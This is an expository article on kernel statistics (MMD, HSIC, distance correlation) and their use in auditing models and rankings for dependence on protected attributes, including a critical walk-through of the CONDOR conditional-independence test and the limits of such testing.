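# Kernel dependence measures as tools for auditing what information models use

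## How kernels measure difference and dependence

Kernel dependence measures are statistics that estimate, from a sample, how far two probability distributions differ or how strongly two variables depend on each other. They use a function called a kernel to score the similarity of every pair of items in the sample. In machine learning, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is widely used to measure difference, and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is widely used to measure dependence. Neither requires the user to assume a particular form of difference or dependence. Both apply to any data for which someone can define a kernel, including images, text, graphs and the internal activations of a neural network.

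That generality is useful for auditing machine-learning models. An auditor may want to know whether a credit score depends on the applicant's race, whether a network still contains information its developer tried to delete, or whether a commercial service still uses the same model as last month. In each case the auditor has samples but no theory of what a violation would look like.

One group of researchers developed most of these methods. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC as a measure of dependence. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) gave the threshold above which an HSIC value counts as evidence of dependence. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account of MMD, combining work that began in 2006.

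### Kernels, features and averages

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ that scores the similarity of two items as the inner product of their feature vectors. The feature map φ turns an item into its feature vector. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the field, gives an example for items with two coordinates, where φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). The inner product of two such vectors equals ⟨x, x′⟩², the square of the items' ordinary inner product, so a program can compute the kernel without building the features. This matters because many useful kernels have a huge number of features. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), has infinitely many. Its value is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how close two items must be to count as similar, and a poor choice can hide a real difference.

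Most of this section uses a much simpler kernel, the equality kernel, which is 1 when two values are equal and 0 otherwise. Its feature vector has one slot for each possible value, with a 1 in the slot for the value that occurred and 0 in every other slot.

The Gram matrix of a sample is the table K of kernel values between all pairs of items, K_ij = k(x_i, x_j). A similarity score k qualifies as a kernel only if, for any sample and any coefficients c₁, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j K_ij over all pairs is never negative. When this condition holds, a feature map exists, even if nobody can write it out. Researchers have built such kernels for strings and graphs, so the methods can be applied to data other than tables of numbers.

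The mean embedding of a distribution P is its average feature vector, μ_P = E[φ(X)] for X drawn from P. The kernel determines how much information about P the mean embedding keeps. With the linear kernel ⟨x, x′⟩, the features are the coordinates, so the mean embedding is the mean of P. The kernel (⟨x, x′⟩ + 1)² keeps the first and second moments. With the equality kernel, the mean embedding lists the probability of each possible value, which fully specifies P when the set of values is finite.

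### The maximum mean discrepancy

MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings, MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Some papers use the name for its square. Multiplying out the square leaves nothing but expected kernel values:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Z)] + E[k(Z, Z′)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Z and Z′ are independent draws from Q. MMD² is the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q. If a model accepts 70% of one group and 50% of another, the equality kernel gives an average similarity of 0.58 within the first group, 0.50 within the second and 0.50 between them, so MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.08. This equals the sum of the squared differences in the acceptance and refusal rates, 0.2² + 0.2². The 2012 paper by Gretton and colleagues shows that, in general, MMD² with this kernel is the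 sum of squared differences between two lists of probabilities.

The word "maximum" comes from a second definition of the same quantity. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, and MMD is the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over functions in that space with norm at most one. The function that attains this maximum, called the witness function, is proportional to E[k(X, t)] − E[k(Z, t)] at each point t, and it indicates where the two distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plotted the witness function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances. It was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

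Identical distributions have an MMD of zero under any kernel, but with some kernels MMD can also be zero for distributions that differ. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0, while half of another group scores −1 and half scores +1, the two means are equal, so MMD is zero under the linear kernel even though the groups have no scores in common. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, MMD² is about 0.35. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects this difference, but it cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ only in other ways, such as the weight of their tails.

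A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero if and only if P = Q. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic for vectors of real numbers, and the equality kernel is characteristic on a finite set of values. If a kernel is not characteristic, a small MMD tells an auditor only that some features have similar averages under P and Q.

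### From difference to dependence

Two variables X and Y are independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their marginals. For an applicant's group and a model's score, the joint distribution describes real applicants. The product of the marginals describes imaginary ones, made by pairing the group of one random applicant with the score of another. HSIC is the squared MMD between the two distributions. The kernel on pairs is a product k(x, x′)·l(y, y′), with k comparing groups and l comparing scores, and the definition expands to

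HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2E[ E′[k(X, X′)] E′[l(Y, Y′)] ]

where (X′, Y′) is an independent copy of (X, Y) and E′ averages over that copy alone.

Equivalently, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y. It is named after the Hilbert-Schmidt norm, because the square root of this sum is the Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the covariance operator, a covariance matrix that may have infinitely many rows and columns. When X and Y are single numbers and both kernels are linear, each variable has one feature and HSIC is the squared covariance. With equality kernels, HSIC is the sum, over all cells of a contingency table, of the squared difference between the joint probability and the product of the marginal probabilities.

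Whether HSIC detects dependence can vary with the choice of kernels. Suppose a third of a lender's applicants are young, a third middle-aged and a third old, coded −1, 0 and 1, and its model accepts all the middle-aged applicants and no others. The covariance between age and decision is zero, and so is HSIC with linear kernels. With equality kernels, HSIC is 4/27, or about 0.15. When both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero if and only if the variables are independent.

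To estimate HSIC from n pairs, compute the Gram matrix K of the first variable and the Gram matrix L of the second, and take

tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal. Multiplying a Gram matrix by H on both sides subtracts its row and column averages. The trace then amounts to multiplying the two centred tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The total is large when pairs of people who are alike in the first variable are also alike in the second. A recent audit of whether models have forgotten deleted training data, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), uses exactly this estimator. The 2007 paper by Gretton and colleagues divides by n² instead. In a sample of a thousand the two versions differ by 0.2%. Either way the work grows with the square of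 the sample size, since every item meets every other.

An experiment in the 2007 paper also shows the benefit of the extra generality. Gretton and colleagues drew two independent variables from a set of benchmark distributions and mixed them by rotating the plane through an angle between 0 and 45 degrees. They then added dimensions of Gaussian noise to each result, for a total of up to four, and scrambled the coordinates. The resulting vectors are dependent at every angle above zero but always uncorrelated, and they note that classical measures such as Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ cannot detect the dependence. A test that divided the space into bins and counted the points in each detected it in one dimension but never in four, even with 2,048 samples. The HSIC tests generally did well near 45 degrees but were unreliable at small angles, where the dependence is weak.

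### Level, power and the permutation test

Random samples from independent variables also give positive HSIC estimates, and the average of these estimates shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. An auditor therefore needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce before treating a positive estimate as evidence of dependence.

Suppose a model accepts two people from group A and refuses two from group B, so its decisions match the groups exactly. With the equality kernel for both variables, K and L are the same 4 × 4 table, with ones where two people share a group and zeros elsewhere. Each row averages 1/2. Centring turns the ones into +1/2 and the zeros into −1/2 in both tables, so multiplying matching entries gives 1/4 in all 16 positions. The trace is the sum of these products, which is 4. Dividing by (4 − 1)² gives HSIC = 4/9.

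A permutation test measures how unusual that value is by recomputing the statistic on shuffled data. With the groups fixed, there are six ways to assign the two acceptances and two refusals. The actual assignment gives 4/9. The reverse assignment, in which the model accepts both members of B, also gives 4/9, because HSIC measures how closely decisions line up with groups, regardless of which group they favour. The other four assignments accept one person from each group and give zero. The p-value is the share of assignments that give at least the observed value, here 2/6 = 1/3. This means that if the two acceptances were assigned at random, a match this strong would occur one time in three.

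With eight people, four per group, and decisions that again match exactly, HSIC is 16/49. That is smaller than 4/9, yet it is far better evidence. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight to accept:

| Acceptances in group A | Number of assignments | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 16/49 |
| 3 or 1 | 32 | 4/49 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |

The p-value is 2/70, or just under 0.03. The raw size of an HSIC estimate therefore means little unless it is compared with estimates from shuffled data.

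The level of such a test, fixed in advance, is the highest rate at which it may report a dependence when the variables are independent. A common choice is 5%, which means the auditor reports a dependence only if the p-value is 0.05 or less. In the eight-person case with four acceptances, only the two exact matches meet this threshold, so the true rate of false alarms is 2/70, or about 2.9%. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) explains why shuffling keeps this rate within the level. If the two variables are independent, reordering one of them doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the original order is statistically no different from the shuffled ones. The guarantee holds only if the auditor counts the original order as one of the permutations.

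Power is the probability that a test detects a difference or dependence that exists. With two people in each group, the p-value cannot be below 1/3, so a test at the 5% level has zero power, even against a model that decides by group alone. Three per group is still too few, since the smallest possible p-value is 2/20. With four per group, the power against that model is 100%, but it falls quickly as the disparity shrinks. Suppose a model accepts each member of A with probability 0.9 and each member of B with probability 0.1. Only a perfect split reaches the 5% level, because every other pattern of decisions has a p-value of at least 1/7. A perfect split has probability 0.9⁸, so the power is about 43%, and more than half of such audits would miss a very large disparity.

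No sample size guarantees that a two-sample test will detect a difference between distributions. Gretton and colleagues (2012) show this with a construction that applies to every two-sample test, whether or not it uses kernels. Draw m² items from a distribution P, and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those items at random. P may be continuous, while Q covers only a finite list. Yet more than 60% of the time, m draws from Q contain no repeats, and such a sample is indistinguishable from m draws from P. When a test finds no difference, the auditor therefore can't conclude that none exists unless they can say what size and kind of difference the test would have detected.

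Real audits involve too many orderings to list, so auditors draw shuffles at random. In 2007 Gretton and colleagues used 200. They also tried a gamma distribution fitted to the statistic's mean and variance in place of the shuffles. The two methods performed identically in their experiments, but the shuffles took about a hundred times as much computation. Researchers have since looked for statistics that need neither. *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test* (2026) describes a version of MMD, due to Chatterjee and Ramdas, that follows a standard normal distribution in large samples when the two distributions are equal, whatever those distributions are. An auditor can then look up the threshold in a table.

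Shuffling also assumes that the pairs are independent draws from one population. Readings taken one after another usually are not independent, and shuffling them destroys their order in time along with any link between the two series. The 2016 review describes one remedy, which is to shift one series in time relative to the other and so keep each series intact.

### When the attribute has two values

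Auditors receive many protected attributes (characteristics, such as race or gender, on which a decision should not depend) as binary variables. In that case, HSIC and MMD measure the same thing. Let the attribute S be 1 for a share p of the population and 0 for the rest, with the equality kernel on S and any kernel on the output Y. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean embeddings of the outputs in the groups with S = 1 and S = 0. The mean embedding over the whole population is then pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀.

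The feature vector of S has two slots, so the difference between the joint embedding and the product embedding has two parts. The part for S = 1 is

pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

and the part for S = 0 is the same vector with the opposite sign. HSIC is the sum of their squared lengths:

HSIC(S, Y) = 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD²(outputs of group 1, outputs of group 0)

We can check the formula on the four-person example, where p is 1/2 and MMD² is 2 because the groups share no outcome. The formula gives 1/4 with divisor n², and multiplying by 16/9 to change the divisor to (n − 1)² gives 4/9 again. The appendix to *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) reaches the same reduction by rearranging sums over a sample, though its printed constant omits the factor of 2 that the equality kernel produces. For an attribute with more than two values, HSIC is the sum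 over groups of each group's squared share times the squared MMD between that group's outputs and everyone's.

A permutation test gives the same p-value whether the auditor computes HSIC or MMD, because shuffling doesn't change the group sizes and so leaves the factor 2p²(1 − p)² in the formula constant. *Universally Consistent K-Sample Tests via Dependence Measures* (2019) states this equivalence. But HSIC values for different attributes are not comparable, because the factor is 0.125 for an even split and 0.0162 when one group makes up a tenth of the population. The same gap in treatment therefore produces an HSIC almost eight times smaller for the attribute with the minority group, and an auditor who ranked attributes by raw HSIC would place such attributes too low.

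### Distance correlation and mutual information

Statisticians had separately developed distance covariance, a dependence measure computed from the distances between pairs of observations. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that distance covariance is a special case of HSIC. They build a kernel from a distance ρ and any fixed point z₀: k(z, z′) = ½[ρ(z, z₀) + ρ(z′, z₀) − ρ(z, z′)]. When both variables use such kernels, the squared distance covariance is four times HSIC. This holds for Euclidean distance and for any other measure of distance that makes the formula a valid kernel.

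Distance correlation is the normalised version of distance covariance. Its square is HSIC(X, Y) divided by the geometric mean of HSIC(X, X) and HSIC(Y, Y), all computed with distance kernels, so the factor of four cancels. Centered kernel alignment, a common score for comparing two networks, uses the same division. Normalising puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not make it more statistically significant. In the four-person example, the two Gram matrices are the same, so the normalised score is 1, but the p-value is still 1/3. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other members of the distance-kernel family can give more powerful tests than the standard distance.

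Mutual information, the usual measure in information theory, is the number of bits that one variable conveys about another. It is not interchangeable with HSIC, though people sometimes treat it that way because both are zero exactly at independence when HSIC uses characteristic kernels. Away from independence, the two do not change in proportion. When a decision matches a two-valued attribute perfectly and the groups are equal in size, mutual information is 1 bit and HSIC with equality kernels is 0.25. If one group is instead a tenth of the population, mutual information falls by about half, to 0.47 bits, while HSIC falls to 0.03. *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) points out that HSIC cannot be read in bits, has no general upper bound of 1 and does not reach 1 when one variable determines the other.

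HSIC and mutual information can differ because HSIC depends on which values the kernel treats as close, while mutual information stays the same under any reversible relabelling of the values. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) lists this sensitivity to geometry as an advantage of HSIC, along with the ease of estimating it from samples. In an audit, however, this sensitivity means that a low HSIC cannot justify a claim such as "the model leaks less than a tenth of a bit".

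### Presence, dependence and use

An auditor who gets a small p-value still has to decide what it is evidence of. Reports on models tend to treat three claims as one, even though each needs different support.

Information about an attribute is present in an input file, a representation (the vector of internal activations that a network computes for an input), or anything else that is statistically dependent on the attribute. The output depends on the attribute if the two are statistically dependent across the population in question. The model uses the attribute if changing it, with all else fixed, would change the output. HSIC directly measures presence and dependence, which are properties of a joint distribution, but not use, which is defined by the effect of a change.

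Suppose that, of the eight applicants in the earlier example, the four members of A live in the north of a city and the four members of B live in the south. One model takes group as an input and accepts the members of A. Another never receives group and accepts everyone with a northern postcode. Both models make the same decisions, so HSIC is 16/49 and the p-value is 2/70 for each. No statistic computed only from groups and decisions can distinguish them, however large the sample. Yet only the first model uses group. If an applicant's group changed but their postcode didn't, the second model's decision would stay the same. Many people would reasonably object to the postcode model too, but their objection has to rest on the effect of its decisions.

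A model can also use information that its output does not statistically depend on. Suppose exam results in group B run ten points below those in group A across the whole range, and a model adds ten points for members of B. The two groups' final scores then have the same distribution, so MMD between them is zero under every kernel, but changing an applicant's group would still move the score by ten points. More commonly, a model encodes information without using it. For example, a network's activations may encode an applicant's gender, inferred from a first name, while the layers that produce the score do not use it.

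Of the three inferences, the safe one is that if a model's output depends on an attribute, the input file contained information about that attribute. This holds when the model computes its output from the file, with at most some random noise unrelated to the attribute.

To test whether a model uses an attribute, the auditor has to change that attribute. They can submit the same files twice, once with each value of the attribute, and apply MMD to the two sets of outputs. Since nothing else differs, a difference between the two output distributions establishes that the model uses the attribute. Equal distributions do not rule out use, because changing the attribute can raise some people's scores and lower others' while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

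## Auditing a ranking for the influence of race and gender

An auditor without access to the model cannot submit the same files twice with a different value of the attribute each time. A regulator, for example, might have only a firm's ranked list of job candidates, along with their qualifications, race and gender. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called CONDOR (Conditional Distance-Correlation for Rankings).

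CONDOR tests whether the ranking R is conditionally independent of the protected attributes Z given the task-relevant features X. Conditional independence means that among people with the same X, knowing a person's protected attributes does not help predict their rank. Suppose a firm ranks candidates on experience alone, and the men have more of it. Gender and rank are then dependent, but conditionally independent given experience. If the firm also marks women down, gender and rank remain dependent among candidates with equal experience.

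### How CONDOR scores a ranking

The method starts with three Gram matrices, K_X, K_Z and K_R, for people's task features, protected attributes and ranks. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a Gaussian kernel for ranks and continuous features, and for categorical features a kernel that falls exponentially with the number of categories on which two people differ.

The next step removes whatever the task features explain, using a matrix known as the ridge residualizer:

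M = I − K_X(K_X + nεI)⁻¹

Here n is the number of people and ε is a small constant, 0.001 by default. For a list y with one value per person, kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting smooth functions, uses the task features to predict the values K_X(K_X + nεI)⁻¹y. The product My is the list of prediction errors, or residuals. Multiplying a Gram matrix by M on both sides replaces every feature of the kernel with its residuals, which gives K̃_Z = MK_ZM and K̃_R = MK_RM.

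For example, suppose the only task feature is whether a candidate has a degree, half of the candidates have one, and the kernel is the equality kernel. M then shrinks the average of each half to about 0.2% of its size and leaves each person's deviation from that average unchanged. If 75% of graduates belong to group A, membership of A (coded 1 or 0) becomes about 0.25 for a graduate in A and −0.75 for a graduate in B. These values show how each person differs from others with the same qualification.

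CONDOR then converts the residual similarities into squared distances, D_ij = K̃_ii + K̃_jj − 2K̃_ij, centres both distance tables and computes their distance correlation. Ferrara and colleagues call the result the Protected Attribution Score, which runs from 0 to 1.

The detour through distances has no effect on the result. Centring removes the terms K̃_ii and K̃_jj, because each is constant along a row or a column, and leaves −2HK̃H. The factors of −2 cancel when the score is normalised, so

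score = tr(K̃_R H K̃_Z H) / √[tr(K̃_R H K̃_R H) · tr(K̃_Z H K̃_Z H)]

This is the normalised HSIC of the residuals. It is very close to an older method, the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012). Ferrara and colleagues use KCI as a baseline, and their formula for its normalised statistic is the same expression. With equal kernels and equal ε, the two methods would give a ranking the same score, but they convert that score to a p-value differently.

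### From score to p-value

An ordinary permutation test does not work here because shuffling gender across all candidates removes its link with experience as well as any link with rank. The shuffled data therefore do not show what a fair ranking would look like.

CONDOR uses a conditional randomization test instead. It keeps each person's task features and rank, and draws new protected attributes for them from a model of Z given X. In the example above, each graduate's new group is A with probability 0.75. These simulated attributes have the right relationship to the task features, but they cannot have influenced the ranking. Ferrara and colleagues repeat the draw 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of simulated scores at least as high as the real one. They do not count the real score among the simulated ones, which raises the maximum false-alarm rate of a 5% test to 51/1001, or 5.1%.

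That figure assumes the auditor knows the distribution of Z given X. In practice the auditor must estimate it, for example with logistic regression, and an error in the estimate can make a fair ranking fail the audit. An older worst-case bound limits the increase in the false alarm rate to the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that such bounds appear to overstate this increase substantially in practice.

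The test also takes a lot of computation. Each simulated set of attributes requires multiplying n × n matrices, where n is the sample size, so the work grows with the cube of n. For a file of 50,000 people, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Ferrara and colleagues point to standard low-rank approximations that reduce the computation.

### Separating direct from indirect influence

If CONDOR finds nothing, gender may still affect rank through experience. Ferrara and colleagues therefore add an HSIC test of plain dependence between Z and R, and read the two results together:

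| HSIC test | CONDOR | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| No dependence | No dependence | No influence |
| Dependence | No dependence | Influence through task features |
| Dependence | Dependence | Direct influence |
| No dependence | Dependence | Causally impossible |

These interpretations assume that the task features cause the ranking, that the ranking does not cause the task features, and that nothing causes the protected attributes. The last assumption rules out a hidden factor that causes both a person's race and their rank, so any dependence between the two must come from race affecting rank. If that dependence remains after conditioning on the task features, race must affect rank through some path that bypasses them.

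Ferrara and colleagues justify the first assumption by saying that the ranker has no information other than X and Z. But the firm might also have used interview notes that the auditor does not have. If those notes differ by race, CONDOR would report direct influence even if the firm never recorded anyone's race.

The "causally impossible" result can occur because influences can cancel. In the earlier example of a model that adds ten points to make up for a ten-point gap in exam results, final scores do not depend on group, so there is no dependence for the HSIC test to detect. But among people with the same exam result, those who receive the extra points score higher, and CONDOR should detect this. An auditor who gets this combination of results should look for a deliberate correction before suspecting a statistical error.

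### Rankings with a known influence

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on simulated groups of 1,000 people, with either five task features and two protected attributes or ten task features and five protected attributes. The parameter β sets how much the protected attributes directly influence the score used for ranking, from no influence at 0 to total influence at 1. The parameter γ sets how closely the task features are related to the protected attributes. The researchers compared CONDOR with an estimate of conditional mutual information, KCI, and partial distance correlation, which adjusts distance correlation for X using the formula for ordinary partial correlation.

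CONDOR gave high p-values wherever β was 0, and p-values below or near 0.05 wherever β was positive. Conditional mutual information did about as well. KCI wrongly rejected independence in two of the cases with β = 0, and partial distance correlation rejected it in every case except β = γ = 0. These maps of p-values can suggest that a test behaves well, but they cannot measure its level or power, which are rates over repeated samples.

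Ferrara and colleagues also report that KCI failed at γ = 1 in the smaller setting. This result is hard to interpret because they give two conflicting descriptions of γ = 1. They generate the task features as X = γT + (1 − γ)Z′ + noise, where T is unrelated to the protected attributes Z, and Z′ is a projection of Z. At γ = 1 the Z′ term vanishes, so X is independent of Z, as they state when they introduce the formula. But when they discuss the results, they state that X contains all the information in Z at γ = 1, and that a correct test should therefore find no conditional dependence. If X is instead independent of Z, a good test should detect direct influence at γ = 1, which fits CONDOR's detections at every γ. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), includes the paper and keeps both descriptions.

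A second experiment used real features from two public datasets, Adult (demographic and work records) and COMPAS (criminal defendants). Ferrara and colleagues predicted each person's outcome once from the task features and once from the protected attributes, then ranked people by a mixture of the two predictions, with weight β on the second. CONDOR, KCI and partial distance correlation rejected independence more often as β rose, but conditional mutual information did not. As a control, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the protected attribute with random noise. CONDOR then gave high p-values at every β, but KCI and partial distance correlation rejected independence, which the researchers count as false alarms.

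This control is easy for CONDOR because the weak point of a randomization test is its model of Z given X, and when Z is noise there is no relationship to learn. The result for partial distance correlation is also puzzling. Its p-value comes from a permutation test, and shuffling noise leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the test should reject only about 5% of the time. Perhaps the software shuffled a different variable, or perhaps the noise also replaced the protected attribute in the mixture that produced the ranking. In the second case, the ranking depended on the noise whenever β was positive, and rejecting was correct. Ferrara and colleagues do not specify which version they ran.

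### Five real datasets

The last experiment applied both tests to five public datasets without any added influence.

| Dataset | People | Task features | Ranking target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 12 | High income |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 9 | Recidivism |
| Law School | 20,798 | 2 | Success in law school |
| Student Performance | 1,044 | 30 | Academic performance |
| Stress Level | 50,000 | 9 | Stress |

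Each dataset has two protected features. Most of the attributes fell under "no influence", while race in the Adult data fell under "direct influence".

In all of these audits, Ferrara and colleagues used the dataset's own target variable as the ranking, not the output of a ranking algorithm. For Adult, this variable is a yes-or-no label for high income, which sorts people into just two positions. The dependence they found between race and income, given twelve other recorded features, therefore describes the people in the dataset and not any model's decisions.

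The causal interpretation does not apply to income either, because its assumptions suit a program that computes its output from X and Z. Income also depends on things the dataset leaves out, such as family wealth and the local job market, and some of these differ by race. Income can also affect recorded features such as marital status, which violates the second assumption. Discrimination by employers may well contribute to the dependence, but the test cannot separate it from these other sources of dependence.

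The "no influence" results need similar care because each rests on two tests that failed to reject the null hypothesis. Ferrara and colleagues recommend reporting such a result as "no evidence of residual use", which is accurate. But they also describe a pass as strong evidence that changing a person's protected attribute, with the task features held fixed, would not change the outcome. This claim is too strong, for at least two reasons besides small samples.

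The test can miss a model's use of the protected attribute when the task features reveal that attribute. In the earlier example of eight applicants, everyone in group A lives in the north of the city and everyone in group B in the south, so postcode predicts group perfectly. If the auditor counts postcode as a task feature, every simulated list of groups is identical to the real one. The p-value is then 1, and even the model that takes group as an input and decides by nothing else passes.

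Opposite influences can also cancel. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) distinguishes tests of whether the conditional covariance is zero on average from tests of whether it is zero at every value of X. CONDOR's score is of the first kind. Suppose half the candidates are experienced, and each half contains as many members of A as of B. Among the experienced, the firm puts members of A in the top half of the ranking with probability 0.8 and members of B with probability 0.2. Among the inexperienced, it does the reverse. The covariance between belonging to A and a top-half place is +0.15 among the experienced and −0.15 among the inexperienced, so the average is zero. Plain dependence is also zero, so neither test would detect any influence, even though the firm uses group in every decision. The full form of KCI can detect this pattern because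 it includes an extra kernel on X that weights different regions separately.

### Why conditional independence is hard to test

Some of these difficulties affect every method. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that when the conditioning variable X is continuous, no valid test of conditional independence has useful power. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, it detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting 5% of rankings at random without looking at the data. The theorem holds even when the protected attribute and the ranking are discrete.

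*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why conditional independence is hard to test. Take a random number C, and let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise. A and B are strongly dependent, but only because of C, so they are conditionally independent given C. Nobody would think to examine that digit, and without it A and B appear to be directly linked. Shah and Peters show that, for any given test, every conditionally dependent distribution has a conditionally independent counterpart that the test cannot distinguish from it. If the test correctly finds no dependence in the counterpart, it must also miss the real dependence.

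The theorem does not apply if X takes only a few values, because the auditor can then run an ordinary independence test within each value. Rounding experience to whole years achieves this but can produce false positives. If the firm counts months, and men have more months than women within each whole year, an auditor who uses the rounded values will find an influence of gender.

Many tests guarantee only that, for each distribution, the false-alarm rate approaches the level as the sample grows, which is weaker than what Shah and Peters require. In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) proved that for any such test, there are dependent distributions on which its power stays barely above the level, however large the sample. However, Sutherland also constructed a test whose power tends to 1 whenever the dependence exceeds a chosen threshold.

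Another solution, which CONDOR relies on, is to know the distribution of Z given X. The unavoidable assumption is then about the model of Z given X, which an auditor can improve using records that contain task features and protected attributes but no ranking. These records are often easier to get.

### Regression error and possible remedies

Hidden decimal digits do not explain why kernel tests go wrong on ordinary data. He and colleagues trace KCI's false alarms to errors in the two regressions on X. Let Δ_R(x) and Δ_Z(x) be the errors in the predicted average features of R and Z at x. Under conditional independence the statistic should be zero on average. With linear kernels on R and Z, its average is instead

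E[ k_X(X, X′) · ⟨Δ_R(X), Δ_R(X′)⟩ · ⟨Δ_Z(X), Δ_Z(X′)⟩ ]

where X′ is an independent copy of X and k_X is the extra kernel on X. Both errors enter as a product, so the damage is greatest when both regressions go wrong at the same values of X. Suppose that rank and the share of men both rise sharply at ten years' experience, and both regressions smooth out the jump. The residuals then move together around ten years, and a firm that ranks on experience alone appears to favour men.

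More data can make this worse because KCI's threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the regression errors stay fixed while the test sample grows, a false alarm becomes almost certain. In two simulated settings, He and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 21% and 10%, whereas auditors usually aim for 5%. Fitting the regressions on separate data does not solve the problem. Tuning k_X for power does not solve it either, since the tuned kernel may pick out the regression errors.

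CONDOR is partly protected against poor predictions of rank because the simulated attributes pass through the same residualizer as the real ones, so prediction errors affect real and simulated scores alike. Only the model of Z given X has to be accurate. This may explain why CONDOR raised fewer false alarms than KCI although their scores are so similar.

Other researchers have tried to improve the regressions. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, notes that kernel tests remain sensitive to the choice of kernel and bandwidth. Bergen and colleagues replaced kernel ridge regression with random forests, which need little tuning. They simulated four conditionally independent settings with seven conditioning variables and samples of 500 to 2,000. In three settings, their test kept close to a 5% false-alarm rate at every sample size, while each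 rival test exceeded 5% in several cases. In the fourth, where both tested variables follow the same rapid wave, their test's rate approached 5% as the sample grew, while most of the rival tests gave a false alarm every time. But their test is of the averaging kind, so, like CONDOR, it misses influences that cancel out.

*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) addresses data that arrive over time. One motivating question is whether customers pay more for car insurance because of their race, after controlling for neighbourhood risk. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against conditional independence on each new batch of data. If conditional independence holds and the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the auditor can check after every batch and stop on reaching 20. He and Sutherland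 adjust the bets so that errors in the estimated distributions do less harm, but the exact guarantee covers only an idealised version of the test. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* describes a different safeguard. If the tested variable adds nothing to X, a predictive model's predictions depend less on that variable as training continues, so errors in the estimated distribution matter less.

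### Screening features and penalising dependence

Developers also use HSIC before and during training, when there is no ranking to audit yet. In *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, Pelegrina and colleagues (2023) measured HSIC between candidate features and the label, expecting a strong dependence to predict unequal model performance between the groups a feature defines. Their 2024 follow-up combined HSIC with Shapley values, which divide a total among the features that contribute to it. Both methods work without a trained model, so they can't show how a model would use a feature.

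A training penalty adds λ·HSIC(Z, f) to the loss, where f is the list of the model's outputs and λ sets the penalty's strength. *Fair Kernel Learning* (Pérez-Suay et al., 2017) takes this approach. With a linear kernel on the outputs, the HSIC estimate is fᵀHK_ZHf/(n − 1)². This is quadratic in f, so kernel ridge regression with the penalty still has an exact solution. Because the kernel is linear, the penalty acts only on the groups' average outputs.

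These penalties push a model towards plain independence, which can conflict with the conditional independence that CONDOR tests. A model trained on the exam data above, with access to group membership, could reduce its penalty by learning to add ten points for group B. CONDOR would then detect direct influence. He and colleagues mention a conditional alternative, CIRCE, which is useful as a penalty but is generally a much worse test than KCI.

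Both uses of HSIC also give little weight to rare groups, because for a two-valued attribute HSIC contains the factor 2p²(1 − p)², where p is one group's share. Suppose one attribute splits people into two equally large groups whose approval rates differ by 5 percentage points, and another separates a 2% minority from everyone else, with a difference of 50 points. With equality kernels, HSIC is 0.00063 for the first attribute and 0.00038 for the second, so the attribute with the smaller gap ranks higher.

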